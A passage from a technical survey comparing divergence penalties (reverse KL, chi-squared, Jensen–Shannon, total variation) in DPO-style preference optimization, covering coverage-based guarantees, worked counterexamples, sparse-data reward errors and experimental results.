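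With a reverse KL penalty, the second bracket is ε√Ĉ − β·KL. As the table shows, Ĉ can be very large even when KL is small, so subtracting β·KL doesn't cap the error. A bounded penalty does worse, because it subtracts at most β times its maximum however large Ĉ becomes. Chi-squared controls coverage, but so does a penalty on the average of t³ under the reference, since C^π is at most the square root of that average. A cap on the density ratio limits C^π directly. Whether a penalty controls coverage depends on whether it grows at least as fast as t² for large t.

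χPO itself has no separate reward model, but the same argument applies. Its policy is the best one for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty, and Huang and colleagues show that this implicit reward is accurate on average for the reference's responses. Because KL is never more than C^π − 1, the added KL term changes only the constants.

### What the χPO theorem says and assumes

Let n be the number of preference pairs, ∣Π∣ the number of policies that training chooses among, and V a limit on differences in implicit reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, the loss against every competitor at once is at most

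V·e^(2R)·√(C\*·log(∣Π∣/δ)/n) + β·C\* + V²·e^(4R)·log(∣Π∣/δ)/(β·n)

For any one competitor, a suitable β reduces this to the first term. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is then proportional to C\*. A developer who doesn't know C\* can set β in proportion to 1/√n, but the loss grows with C\* instead of √C\*. This triples the bound for a competitor with a coefficient of 9. When a set of candidate reward models defines the policies, one value of β gives the better rate for every competitor, but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data.

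The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If one response scores R points above another, people prefer the lower-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^R). When R is large, almost every comparison has the same outcome, so the data carry little information about the exact size of the gap.

The theorem describes how the loss scales but is useless for predicting its numerical value. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log∣Π∣ of about 10¹⁰. With R = 1, V = 2, a competitor with a coefficient of 2 and a target loss of 0.1, the bound requires hundreds of trillions of comparisons.

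The result assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of its objective, that the policies searched include the best one for the true reward under the combined penalty, and that differences in implicit reward stay below V. Huang and colleagues argue that this last assumption requires nothing extra under their penalty, because the best policy already satisfies it. It might otherwise seem to assume the conclusion, since it also limits every density ratio to roughly V/β.

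The corresponding assumption would be unreasonable for DPO. If the true reward has a range of 1 and β is 0.01, the earlier limits on density ratios allow a ratio of about 101 under the combined penalty and about 10⁴³ under reverse KL. Any set of policies that includes the best one under reverse KL may therefore have to include a policy with a ratio that large, and a bound based on the largest ratio would then be too loose to be useful.

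The guarantees also depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. If preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score describes them. A natural goal in that case is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems with the same reference policy, and in each such a policy exists with a maximum density ratio of at most 2 relative to the reference. They prove that every algorithm stays a fixed distance from the goal in at least one of the two, however much data it has. Good coverage of the winning policy is no longer enough because the data must also show how it fares against rivals.

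*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reaches a similar result for a DPO variant that also uses numerical ratings. With a chi-squared penalty added to reverse KL, the variant's guarantee depends on the competitor's coverage, while with reverse KL alone it depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. According to the paper, KL alone is strictly suboptimal in the worst case, but the two penalties differ little if no policy in the class can move far from the reference.

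These results are compatible with papers that obtain single-policy guarantees with KL. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that coverage of the best policy is necessary and sufficient, but it measures success by reward minus the KL penalty, whereas the χPO theorem concerns true reward alone.

### The four-response example

The earlier four-response example from Huang and colleagues shows what can go wrong without the guarantee. The true rewards are ½ for a₀, 1 for a₁, and 0 for a₂ and a₃, but a₁ and a₂ each have a reference probability of only 1/(2n). For large n, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither appears in the n pairs, and training may then swap their scores.

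An algorithm can't be expected to match the reward of a policy that always gives a₁, because that policy has a coefficient of 2n. A policy that always gives a₀ has a coefficient of 2, so a good algorithm should come close to its reward of ½. The regret is how far the trained policy's reward falls short of ½.

Under reverse KL with the wrong reward function, let x = exp(1/(2β)). The policy gives a₀ with probability close to

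x / (x + x²/n + 1)

The x²/n in the denominator comes from a₂, which the policy wrongly favours, and the 1 comes mainly from a₃, which it fails to suppress. At β = 1/(2 log n), x equals n, the policy splits its responses between a₀ and a₂, and the regret is about ¼. For smaller β, the regret rises towards ½. In that range the policy also gives every response in the data less often than the reference does, including a₀, which people preferred to a₃. Researchers have seen this in practice too, as DPO often lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

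Doubling β changes the outcome. At β = 1/log n, x equals √n and the regret is about

1/(√n + 2)

For n = 10,000, the regret is 0.25 at β = 0.054 and 0.0098 at β = 0.109. In the four-response problem alone, a well-chosen β makes the regret of reverse KL shrink like 1/√n, the same rate that the theorem guarantees for χPO. This differs from Huang and colleagues' description of the example as one where no β gives DPO performance comparable to χPO's.

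The paper doesn't work out the bounded penalties. The figures for them below come from direct calculation, not from Huang and colleagues.

Under the total variation rule derived earlier, the policy always gives a₂ if β is below ½, and the regret is ½. If β is between ½ and 1, the policy keeps the probability of a₀ at one half and moves the rest to a₂, for a regret of ¼. If β is above 1, it stays at the reference, whose regret is ¼ − 1/(2n). Training with a total variation penalty therefore never improves on the reference in this example, whatever the value of β.

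With the Jensen–Shannon penalty, the policy's limit as n grows depends on E = exp(1/β). The policy gives a₂ a share that doesn't vanish when E exceeds (1 + √33)/4 ≈ 1.69, or equivalently when β is below 1.91. In that range it gives a₀ with probability 1/(2(E − 1)), which falls as β falls. Above β = 1.91, a₂ receives almost no probability, but the penalty is so heavy that a₃ keeps much of its own. The best compromise is at the threshold, where the policy gives a₀ 73 percent of the time and the regret stays at about 0.136 even with more data.

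| Penalty | Lowest regret for large n | β |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.25 | above 1 |
| Forward KL | 0.167 | 0.67 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.136 | 1.91 |
| Reverse KL | about 1/(√n + 2) | 1/log n |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | about 1/(8√n) or lower | 1/√n gives the value shown |

The thresholds from the two-class problem explain the pattern. Suppose a class with probability 1/n is absent from the data and its learned score is too high by one point. Keeping that class below half of all responses when n is 10,000 requires β above about 0.0002 for chi-squared, 0.11 for reverse KL and 1.8 for Jensen–Shannon. As n grows, the first two thresholds fall towards zero, so a developer can weaken the penalty as the data improve. The Jensen–Shannon threshold stays near 1.8, so a developer who relies on it for protection against unseen responses must keep the penalty strong enough to suppress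 legitimate learning as well.

The example is pessimistic. It assumes that only two reward functions are possible and that training picks the wrong one whenever the data allow it. If training chose between them at random, the regrets would be lower on average, but for the penalties with a finite tail slope they would still not shrink to zero.

### A lower bound for every β

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to show that reverse KL fails at every β. The model receives the four-response problem half the time and the second prompt the other half. On the second prompt, a₀ has a small reward ζ = log 2/(2 log n), every other response has zero reward, and the reward model is correct.

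The two prompts require different values of β. On the four-response prompt, β must be above 1/(2 log n) to avoid the error. But then the exponent ζ/β on the other prompt is less than log 2, so the policy gives a₀ at most two thirds of the time, even though nothing is wrong with the reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 6 percent, the regret is at least 1/16 when β is at or below 1/(2 log n) and at least 0.043/log n when β is at or above it. On the same problem, χPO's regret shrinks like 1/√n.

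The gap is small in absolute terms. For a million pairs, direct calculation gives a regret of about 0.006 for reverse KL at its best β and about 0.00006 for the combined penalty at β = 0.001, both under one percent of the reward range. But reverse KL reaches 0.006 only with a β close to 0.07, and at half that value its regret exceeds 0.1. A developer can't observe true reward to tune β, so the wide range of β that works for χPO may matter more than the difference at the best setting.

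### Does adding a supervised loss to DPO suffice?

Liu, Lu and colleagues keep the KL penalty and get a single-policy guarantee by setting the policy against an adversary that chooses the reward model. The policy tries to earn a high reward, while the adversary must balance lowering the policy's score against fitting the preference data. The adversary has little freedom where the data are plentiful, but where they are sparse it can assign low scores without fitting the data any worse, so the policy gains nothing by moving there. Theorists call this pessimism, which χPO gets from its penalty rather than from an adversary.

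Liu and colleagues prove that, with N preference pairs, the loss against a competitor shrinks like 1/√N. The constant depends on the square of their coverage measure and on the competitor's KL divergence from the reference, but not on the trained policy's coverage. A KL penalty is therefore compatible with a single-policy guarantee, provided that the pessimism comes from something else.

The contest is hard to run with a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order of the two players, so that the reward model moves first and the policy responds. The problem then collapses into a single loss, which is DPO's loss plus

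η·β × (average of −log π over good responses)

where η sets the weight and the good responses can be the preferred ones in the dataset. The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the method cheap and easy to add to existing training.

The paper illustrates the benefit of the supervised term with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities. It is lowest when the second response has zero probability, and it does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided between the first and third. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore minimizes the loss. The supervised term rewards a high probability for the first response, so adding it leads the policy to give that response every time.

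Huang and colleagues criticize the step that swaps the players. The swap is valid if the set of possible reward models is convex, which roughly means that any mixture of two reward models in the set is also in the set. Liu and colleagues state a slightly weaker condition. Sets of neural networks are generally not convex, and Huang and colleagues prove that the supervised loss can fail without convexity.

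The proof uses the two-prompt problem. When the data contain neither a₁ nor a₂ for the four-response prompt, the two reward functions fit the data equally well. They lead to policies that differ only in that one favours a₁ and the other favours a₂ by the same amount. Because the reference gives a₁ and a₂ equally often, a supervised term averaged over its responses has the same value for both policies. Adding this term, at any weight, therefore doesn't help training choose between them, and the lower bounds for reverse KL hold with or without it.

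The failure depends on having no reward function between the two. Suppose their average, which scores a₀, a₁ and a₂ all at ½, is also available. It fits the data as well as the other two and gives a policy the least to gain, so it would be selected if the reward model is chosen first. The resulting policy doesn't favor a₁ or a₂ over a₀, and it gives a₀ almost always when β is small. Huang and colleagues have shown that the proof for the supervised loss needs something like convexity. Their example can't show whether large neural networks, which can represent many intermediate reward functions, fail in the same way.

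### When the data come from another model

The χPO guarantee measures coverage against the reference because it assumes that the reference produced the data. Developers often train on preference datasets from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study this case and describe two ways sparse data can mislead training. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks better than it is because it has few comparisons, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good response looks worse than it is for the same reason, and training makes it less likely, which damages a reference model that was already good.

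The Type I proof uses three responses. In one version, the first two have a true reward of 1 and the third has 0. The reference gives them probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Almost all of the N comparisons are between the first two, but each has a 1/N chance of being between the first and the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is one point worse still wins 27 percent of the time, so the chance that the third response appears in exactly one comparison and wins it is at least about one in ten.

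That single label is enough to make DPO's policy worse. Even when the parameters for the first two responses are already correct, DPO's training loss keeps falling as the third becomes likelier. The policies in this example can't make any response more than e times as likely as another, so training stops when all three are equally likely. By then, average true reward has dropped from 0.84 to 0.67. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO loses more than 0.15 in average true reward at every β, and that χPO does so at any β up to 1/3.

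Chi-squared doesn't help because it compares the policy with the reference instead of with the responses in the data. The final policy's coverage coefficient against the reference is only 1.24, so the penalty is slight. Its coefficient against the data is about 0.22N for N comparisons, or 2,200 when N is 10,000. The change-of-measure bound requires the coefficient against the data, since the reward model is accurate only on the distribution it was trained on.

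Rashidinejad and Tian note that their result doesn't contradict the χPO theorem, because it violates the theorem's assumption about the data. Later theory has begun to separate the reference policy from the policy that generates the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) observes that several recent analyses assume that the reference policy generates the data, and it allows another policy to do so if that policy covers the relevant responses.

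In the Type II proof, the reference is already the best policy, but the data rarely include its best response. An unlucky label makes that response look bad, and training suppresses it. With a probability of about one in ten or more, average true reward falls by more than 0.1. The result applies to DPO at every β, with or without a supervised loss, and to χPO at any β up to 1. A single-policy guarantee doesn't protect against this loss, because it only ensures matching policies that the data cover, and these data don't cover the reference. When the reference generates the data, its coverage coefficient is 1 and the guarantee does protect against the loss.

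Rashidinejad and Tian also object to the four-response example because training in it changes the probabilities of responses that never appear in the data, which they say would not happen in gradient-based training. They are right if every response has its own parameter. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to a restricted set of reward functions, which forces the model to extrapolate. Language models share parameters across responses, so training on one response does change the probabilities of others, though not necessarily in the direction the example requires.

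Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER, drops the penalty for diverging from the reference. It combines the adversarial reward model with a bonus for varied responses. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the competitor, regardless of which model produced the data. Unlike the corresponding bound for the supervised loss, it has no term for the competitor's distance from the reference, which can be large for a good policy whose responses the reference rarely produces.

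POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example when its supervised term has enough weight, but it still fails in the Type II example. For that case, Rashidinejad and Tian adjust the preference labels during training. The label of a rarely compared pair drifts towards the preference the model already has, so the pair soon stops affecting the model, while often-compared pairs keep their influence. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the model's preferences stay near their starting point for rarely compared pairs and approach the observed preferences for often-compared ones, but their proof covers only models with a separate parameter for each response.

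## Do guarantees proved for general f-divergences hold for Jensen–Shannon and total variation?

The guarantees mostly do not hold for Jensen–Shannon and total variation. Two recent papers prove that a policy can learn quickly under broad families of f-divergence penalties. The result for training on a fixed dataset requires a curvature that neither Jensen–Shannon nor total variation has. The result for training with fresh human feedback excludes total variation and covers Jensen–Shannon, but with a constant that can be nearly as large as one divided by the probability of the rarest response. Guarantees of slower learning still hold for both penalties.

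### Curvature and reward errors

Under the best policy, β·f′(t(y)) equals the learned score r(y) minus a constant λ. If one response's score rises by a small amount d while λ stays put, its density ratio rises by d/(β·f″(t)). Its probability therefore rises by

(d/β) × π_ref(y)/f″(t(y))

The lower the curvature f″ is at the current density ratio, the further a given reward error moves the policy.

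| Penalty | f″(t) | π_ref/f″(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | π_ref |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 1 + 1/t | π/(1 + t) |
| Reverse KL | 1/t | π |
| J-divergence | 1/t + 1/t² | π·t/(1 + t) |
| Forward KL | 1/t² | π·t |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2t(1 + t)) | 2π·(1 + t) |
| Total variation | 0 except at t = 1 | no finite value |

The constant λ also adjusts, which can hide the effect. Suppose a policy draws half its responses from a single one-in-a-million class. A small rise d in the class's score then raises its share by 0.25·d/β under reverse KL and by 1.5·d/β under Jensen–Shannon, which is only six times as much.

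Under a Jensen–Shannon penalty, a tiny change in score can greatly shift the split between two rare classes of response. Suppose each class has a reference probability of one in a million, and the policy gives each a quarter of its responses. If one class's score rises by 0.00001β, the split between them changes from 50–50 to 91–9. At β = 0.1, that rise is a millionth of a point, far too small to detect in preference data. Under reverse KL, the same rise multiplies the odds between the two classes by 1.00001.

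Under total variation, a small error can move all the responses at once if it carries a class's advantage across the threshold of β.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) calculate how much data generated by the reference policy a learner needs. In a contextual bandit, a policy chooses one response to a prompt and receives a reward. Their main results assume that each sample includes a noisy numerical reward, and they extend these results to pairwise comparisons.

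They measure success by the regularised gap. The value of a policy is its average true reward minus β times its divergence from the reference, and the gap is how far the trained policy's value falls below the best possible value. Let g be the gap the developer will accept and N the number of reward functions that the learner must tell apart. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of samples is:

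reverse KL: at most D²·log N/(β·g), and at least M·log N/(β·g) in the worst case
f with curvature at least α everywhere: log N/(α·β·g)

M is the largest density ratio of the best policy. D² is the average, over that policy's responses, of how large the squared reward error at each response can be relative to the average squared error on the data. M and D² both measure single-policy coverage, though they don't match exactly. The second line has no coverage term. Such an f is α-strongly convex, with α = 1 for chi-squared.

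Coverage drops out because two effects of rarity cancel. Among n samples, a response appears about n·π_ref(y) times, so the squared error of its estimated reward is roughly 1/(n·π_ref(y)). The loss from an error is roughly the squared error times the policy's sensitivity, which is π_ref(y)/(β·f″(t)). Multiplying the two gives

1/(β·n·f″(t))

and π_ref has disappeared. For chi-squared this is the same for every response, however rare. Reverse KL leaves a factor of t, forward KL t², and Jensen–Shannon 2t(1 + t). These factors are rough upper limits, since the adjustment of λ can reduce them.

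The proof makes this exact. Zhao and colleagues treat the best attainable value as a function of the reward scores. The regularised gap is the error of a straight-line approximation to that function, and the function bends little when f curves strongly. They obtain

gap ≤ (average squared reward error under π_ref)/(α·β)

Fitting rewards by least squares to samples from the reference controls exactly this average, so the learner needs no pessimism.

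For reverse KL, the corresponding bound averages the squared error under a policy somewhere between the trained policy and the best one. Controlling this average for an arbitrary reward estimate would require coverage of many policies. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by lowering each response's estimate until it is, with high probability, no higher than the true reward. As the estimates move from these lowered values towards the true rewards, the most underestimated responses gain probability. The average squared error is therefore greatest under the best policy, so coverage of that policy is enough.

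The lower bound for reverse KL uses two responses, one of which has a reference probability of 1/M. That response's reward advantage is close to β log(M − 1), the threshold at which a reverse KL policy produces it half the time. The policy therefore depends heavily on the response's reward, but only about n/M of the n samples provide information about that reward, so no algorithm can remove the factor of M.

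None of reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation is strongly convex. The curvature of the first two falls towards zero as the density ratio t grows, and total variation has zero curvature everywhere except at its corner. If every policy that the scores could produce had a density ratio of at most 1,000, the proof would still work with the lowest curvature in that range. That curvature is 1/1,000 for reverse KL and about 1/2,000,000 for Jensen–Shannon, so the sample bound would be about 2,000 times larger for Jensen–Shannon than for reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues leave general f-divergences as an open problem.

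Their simulations agree with the theory for reverse KL and chi-squared, the only penalties they test. In problems with two responses, the gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n under both penalties. Poorer coverage raised the gap under reverse KL but not under chi-squared. They then tried 100 responses with randomly drawn features and three reference policies, one uniform and two concentrated on the worst responses. As data accumulated, the curves for the three policies converged under chi-squared but not under reverse KL.

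A third test used MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with the ten digits as answers. One reference policy chose uniformly, and the other answered "0" half the time and chose uniformly otherwise. The reverse KL results differed at small sample sizes and converged later, while the chi-squared results converged quickly. This is a mild test because the second policy only halves the probability of the other nine digits. In the 100-response test, no response had a reference probability below one in 2,000.

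### The regularised gap and true reward

A small regularised gap doesn't guarantee a high true reward. Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing coverage term to the strongly convex penalty, which keeps both the trained policy and the best policy close to the reference. A response that the reference almost never gives may have a high true reward, but the best policy for the penalised objective also rarely gives it, so having no information about it adds little to the learner's regularised gap.

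*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines separate gaps for true reward and for the regularised objective. They are easy to connect. For any competitor,

loss of true reward ≤ regularised gap + β × (competitor's divergence from the reference)

Coverage returns through the last term. For chi-squared, that divergence is (C\* − 1)/2, where C\* is the competitor's coverage coefficient. With a root-mean-square reward error of ε under the reference, the bound of Zhao and colleagues gives a total of at most

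ε²/β + β(C\* − 1)/2

At the best β, this equals ε√(2(C\* − 1)), which has the same form as the guarantee behind χPO. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n, the fast 1/n rate is also lost.

The same inequality shows why any guarantee for a bounded penalty must assume coverage. Under Jensen–Shannon, the last term is at most 0.69β for any competitor. Without that assumption, a guarantee of a small regularised gap would put the policy within about 0.69β of the highest possible true reward, even if the best response never appeared in the data.

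The four-response example shows the contradiction. If neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, the learner can't tell which of them is the good response. Whatever policy it chooses, its true reward is at most ½ either when a₁ is good or when a₂ is good. A policy that always gives the good response has a regularised value of at least 1 − 0.69β under Jensen–Shannon and 1 − β under total variation. At β = 0.1, the learner's regularised gap in that case is therefore at least 0.43 or 0.4, respectively. These bounds hold for every n because a₁ and a₂ are made rarer as n grows.

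When the tail slope is unbounded, always giving a₁ is no longer a competitor for large n, because the penalty exceeds the reward. The penalty is β log(2n) under reverse KL and about βn under chi-squared.

A guarantee with a slower convergence rate holds for any penalty if the learner uses pessimistic reward estimates. In reviewing earlier work, Zhao and colleagues show that the regularised gap is then at most the average underestimate of reward under the best policy. Their argument is for reverse KL, but the penalty terms cancel, so the same steps apply to Jensen–Shannon and total variation. However, the best policy under a bounded penalty may have poor coverage. If it draws half its responses from a class with probability one in a million under the reference policy, its coverage coefficient is about 250,000.

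Some analyses instead assume that policies near the reference have limited density ratios. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* states this condition for policies within a fixed forward or reverse KL of the reference. The limit may still be very high. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, a forward KL of 0.1 allows a ratio of about 95,000, and a reverse KL of 0.1 allows about 12,000.

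### Learning with fresh comparisons

Wu and colleagues study online training, in which people compare new responses as the policy changes. In each round, their first algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy and records which one a person prefers. It then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and adds a bonus where the scores are uncertain. The next policy is the best one for these optimistic scores.

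They measure regret, here the sum of the regularised gaps over T rounds, and prove that with high probability it is at most a constant times

(1/β) × C_f × d × log(N·T)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising given the earlier ones. If d grows slowly, the average gap per round shrinks almost like 1/T. Wu and colleagues say that this logarithmic regret holds regardless of the choice of f, within their conditions.

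The choice of f enters through C_f. They define it as the largest value of h′/h, where h is the inverse of f′, over all responses and all reward functions in a set that contains the candidates and their mixtures. Since h(f′(t)) = t, the derivative h′ equals 1/f″(t), and

C_f = largest value of 1/(t·f″(t))

For reverse KL this is 1 at every density ratio. Wu and colleagues' mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL gives 1/(1 + 2t), which is below 1. Their doubled form of Jensen–Shannon gives

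1 + t

so C_f is one more than the largest density ratio that any of those reward functions can produce.

That ratio can be very large. In the doubled form, a reward advantage of 1.1β is enough to move half the responses into a class that had a one-in-a-million probability, which makes C_f at least 500,001. At β = 0.1, the bound then contains a factor of about five million, not counting d and the logarithm. The regularised gap in one round can't be much larger than the reward range, so the bound is uninformative until training has run for millions of rounds. The bound is reasonable only under a heavy penalty. If the reward range is ½β, for example, no response can become more than 4.7 times as likely, and C_f is at most 5.7.

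Wu and colleagues don't mention this case when they discuss the constant C_f. They say it is generally difficult to calculate, and they discuss it for reverse KL, forward KL, the chi-squared mixture and the J-divergence. They list Jensen–Shannon among the divergences that meet their conditions but give no constant for it. For forward KL they report only that C_f is at least 1 and that the bound is looser, though in their derivation h′/h equals t, which makes the constant the largest density ratio. They list whether constants of this kind are necessary as an open question.

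Their conditions on f are the ones f-DPO needs, so they exclude total variation and chi-squared on its own, even though chi-squared has the best bound for a fixed dataset.

A second algorithm avoids calculating the bonus and instead samples responses mainly in proportion to π_ref/f″(t), so that people compare the responses to which the policy is most sensitive. Wu and colleagues prove that its gap shrinks like 1/T once T is large enough. The constant in this bound involves the sum of π_ref/f″(t) over all responses, taken at its largest across the reward functions considered. The sum is 1 for reverse KL, C^π for forward KL and 1 + C^π for their version of Jensen–Shannon, so the bounds for the last two again depend on the coverage of every policy those reward functions produce.

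Wu and colleagues ran simulations with ten responses and a reward model with 25 parameters. The second algorithm did best, and sampling directly from the current best policy was competitive. Gaps were smaller under the chi-squared mixture and the J-divergence than under reverse KL, as expected from the constants. But each gap is measured on a different objective, and at the same β, the chi-squared mixture is three times as steep as reverse KL for small changes and the J-divergence is twice as steep, so the smaller gaps don't show that the policies gave better responses. The simulations did not include Jensen–Shannon.

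### What online feedback corrects

A policy trained on a fixed dataset can move onto responses that nobody has rated, but online training collects ratings for those responses. Suppose the reference produces a class of responses one time in a million, and the reward model scores that class one point too high. The model predicts that the class wins 73 percent of comparisons with ordinary responses, but it wins only half because it is no better than they are. A hundred such comparisons would expose the error. Getting them would take about 50 million pairs sampled from the reference, but only about 200 from a policy that produces the class half the time.

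Optimism also gives a guarantee that has a slower rate but needs no curvature. If the scores are never below the true rewards, the current policy's regularised gap is at most the average overestimate under that policy. The penalty terms cancel again, so this holds for total variation and Jensen–Shannon. New comparisons come from the current policy, so they reduce the errors that enter this average, and the total regret grows roughly like √T, with no factor that depends on how rare responses are. For realistic T, this describes Jensen–Shannon better than the logarithmic bound, which has a very large constant.

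The correction requires new human judgements throughout training. If developers train the reward model once and then optimise against it, as Gao and colleagues did in their overoptimization experiments, new responses provide no new information about true reward. Even with new judgements, the policy has to give bad responses before people can reject them. The regret bound limits only the average loss from those responses, so it offers little protection if a single response can do serious harm.

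## What have experiments with different penalties found?

Most experiments have compared average response quality, not how often the trained policy gives responses that the reference almost never gave. In short training runs, a Jensen–Shannon penalty has matched reverse KL on average quality or done slightly better. Adding chi-squared to reverse KL has kept policies from getting worse in longer or weakly penalised runs. Both results depend on the coefficient β, how the training program estimates the penalty, and when training stops.

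### Jensen–Shannon and forward KL

The early comparisons date from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO on Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. To measure diversity, they drew 25 responses to each test prompt and calculated the share of two-word sequences that were distinct, shown in the last column below.

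| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct pairs of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. All six percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests there were 256 test pairs. If so, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by one pair, while reverse KL and forward KL differ by 33. The table is good evidence that forward KL increased variety and lowered accuracy, but it doesn't show that reverse KL is more accurate than Jensen–Shannon.

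The accuracy figure also doesn't measure overoptimization, because it covers only responses already in the dataset. A policy could rank all of them correctly while giving most of its probability to other responses. A second experiment, with GPT-2-large on film reviews, used a sentiment classifier both as the reward and as the measure of success, so there was no reward-model error to exploit. All the f-DPO runs in that experiment used β = 0.1. At equal β, Wang and colleagues' form of Jensen–Shannon is half as steep as reverse KL for small changes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

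Wang and colleagues also tried the penalties in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Training became unstable when they subtracted a Jensen–Shannon or forward KL penalty from the reward. They attribute this to the penalty values, which vary much more widely than those of reverse KL. That is surprising for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a low maximum.

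The formula they print for this variant is a likely explanation for the instability. It averages f(t) over the policy's responses, whereas an f-divergence averages f(t) over the reference's. For a response that has become a thousand times more likely, f(t) in their form of Jensen–Shannon is 686, compared with a reverse KL term of 6.9. The correct term for a response drawn from the policy is f(t)/t, which is only 0.69. The error would be worse for forward KL, because the average of −log t under the policy is minus the reverse KL, and subtracting it rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. If the code follows the printed formula, the instability is not caused by bounded penalties as such. Training went better when they computed the divergence as a separate loss.

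### Jensen–Shannon in reinforcement learning

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, replaced the KL penalty in PPO with other penalties while keeping a learned reward model. They trained LLaMA 7B on AlpacaFarm with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices had about 0.2 percent as many parameters as the model. They used β = 0.02 for every penalty and ran each configuration three times. At several points in training, a pool of language models compared the model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The SFT model won 37.0 percent of these comparisons. The table gives the trained models' win rates at step 100, after which most of them levelled off.

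| Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| KL, standard estimate | 46.7 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 47.1 |
| KL, negative values set to zero | 47.5 |
| None | 48.2 |
| KL, Bregman estimate | 49.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 49.8 |

Jensen–Shannon ranked first and led every alternative from step 60 onward, but the margins were small. With 805 instructions, the sampling error of a single win rate is about 1.8 points, although some of that error cancels when comparing two models on the same instructions.

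The choice of estimator mattered almost as much as the choice of divergence. The standard and Bregman estimates both average to the reverse KL, yet their win rates differ by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points between the standard estimate and Jensen–Shannon. PPO includes each token's penalty in that token's reward, so the individual values matter as well as their average. If the policy makes a token more likely by a small fraction δ, the token's density ratio t is 1 + δ. The standard estimate, log t, is then about δ, while the Bregman estimate, 1/t − 1 + log t, is about δ²/2. The Bregman estimate therefore barely penalizes small changes, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the true KL grew faster with it, as it did with no penalty.

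Their Jensen–Shannon estimate is also some way from the divergence of that name. One half of the divergence is an average over the policy's responses and the other half an average over the reference's, but the program drew every token from the policy and set negative values to zero. For a token with ratio t, the penalty before multiplying by β is

½ log(2t/(1 + t)) if t is above 1
½ log(2/(1 + t)) if t is below 1

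In the second case the policy has already made the token less likely, and penalising it makes it less likely still, which pushes the policy further from the reference.

This version of the Jensen–Shannon penalty is at most 0.347β on any one token, or 0.007 at β = 0.02. Under the standard KL estimate at the same β, the penalty on a token that has become a thousand times more likely is 0.138. A policy trained with this version of Jensen–Shannon could therefore put one very unusual token in every response with almost no penalty. This would affect the win rate only if the judges disliked the token.

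The experiment did show the usual overoptimization. Win rates were highest at a KL of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token, or 10 to 24 for a 200-token response, and fell at larger distances. With no penalty, the KL at step 180 was six times as high as under the standard estimate, but the win rate was still 47 to 49 percent. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA keeps the model near the reference because most of the weights can't change. They lacked the hardware to test this by training all the weights without a penalty.

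They also measured factual accuracy, which the win rate may miss, by asking the models for biographies of 183 people and checking the individual claims. The SFT model's claims were correct 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent after training with KL, 38.2 percent with Jensen–Shannon and 38.4 percent with no penalty. The biographies also grew longer, from 121 tokens for the SFT model to 171 with KL and 199 with Jensen–Shannon. Since win rates rose with length during the first 100 steps, part of Jensen–Shannon's lead may reflect longer answers.

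### Chi-squared and KL on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared DPO with χPO, whose penalty adds chi-squared divergence to reverse KL. They trained Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, on the summarization dataset TL;DR, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The figures are win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

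| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
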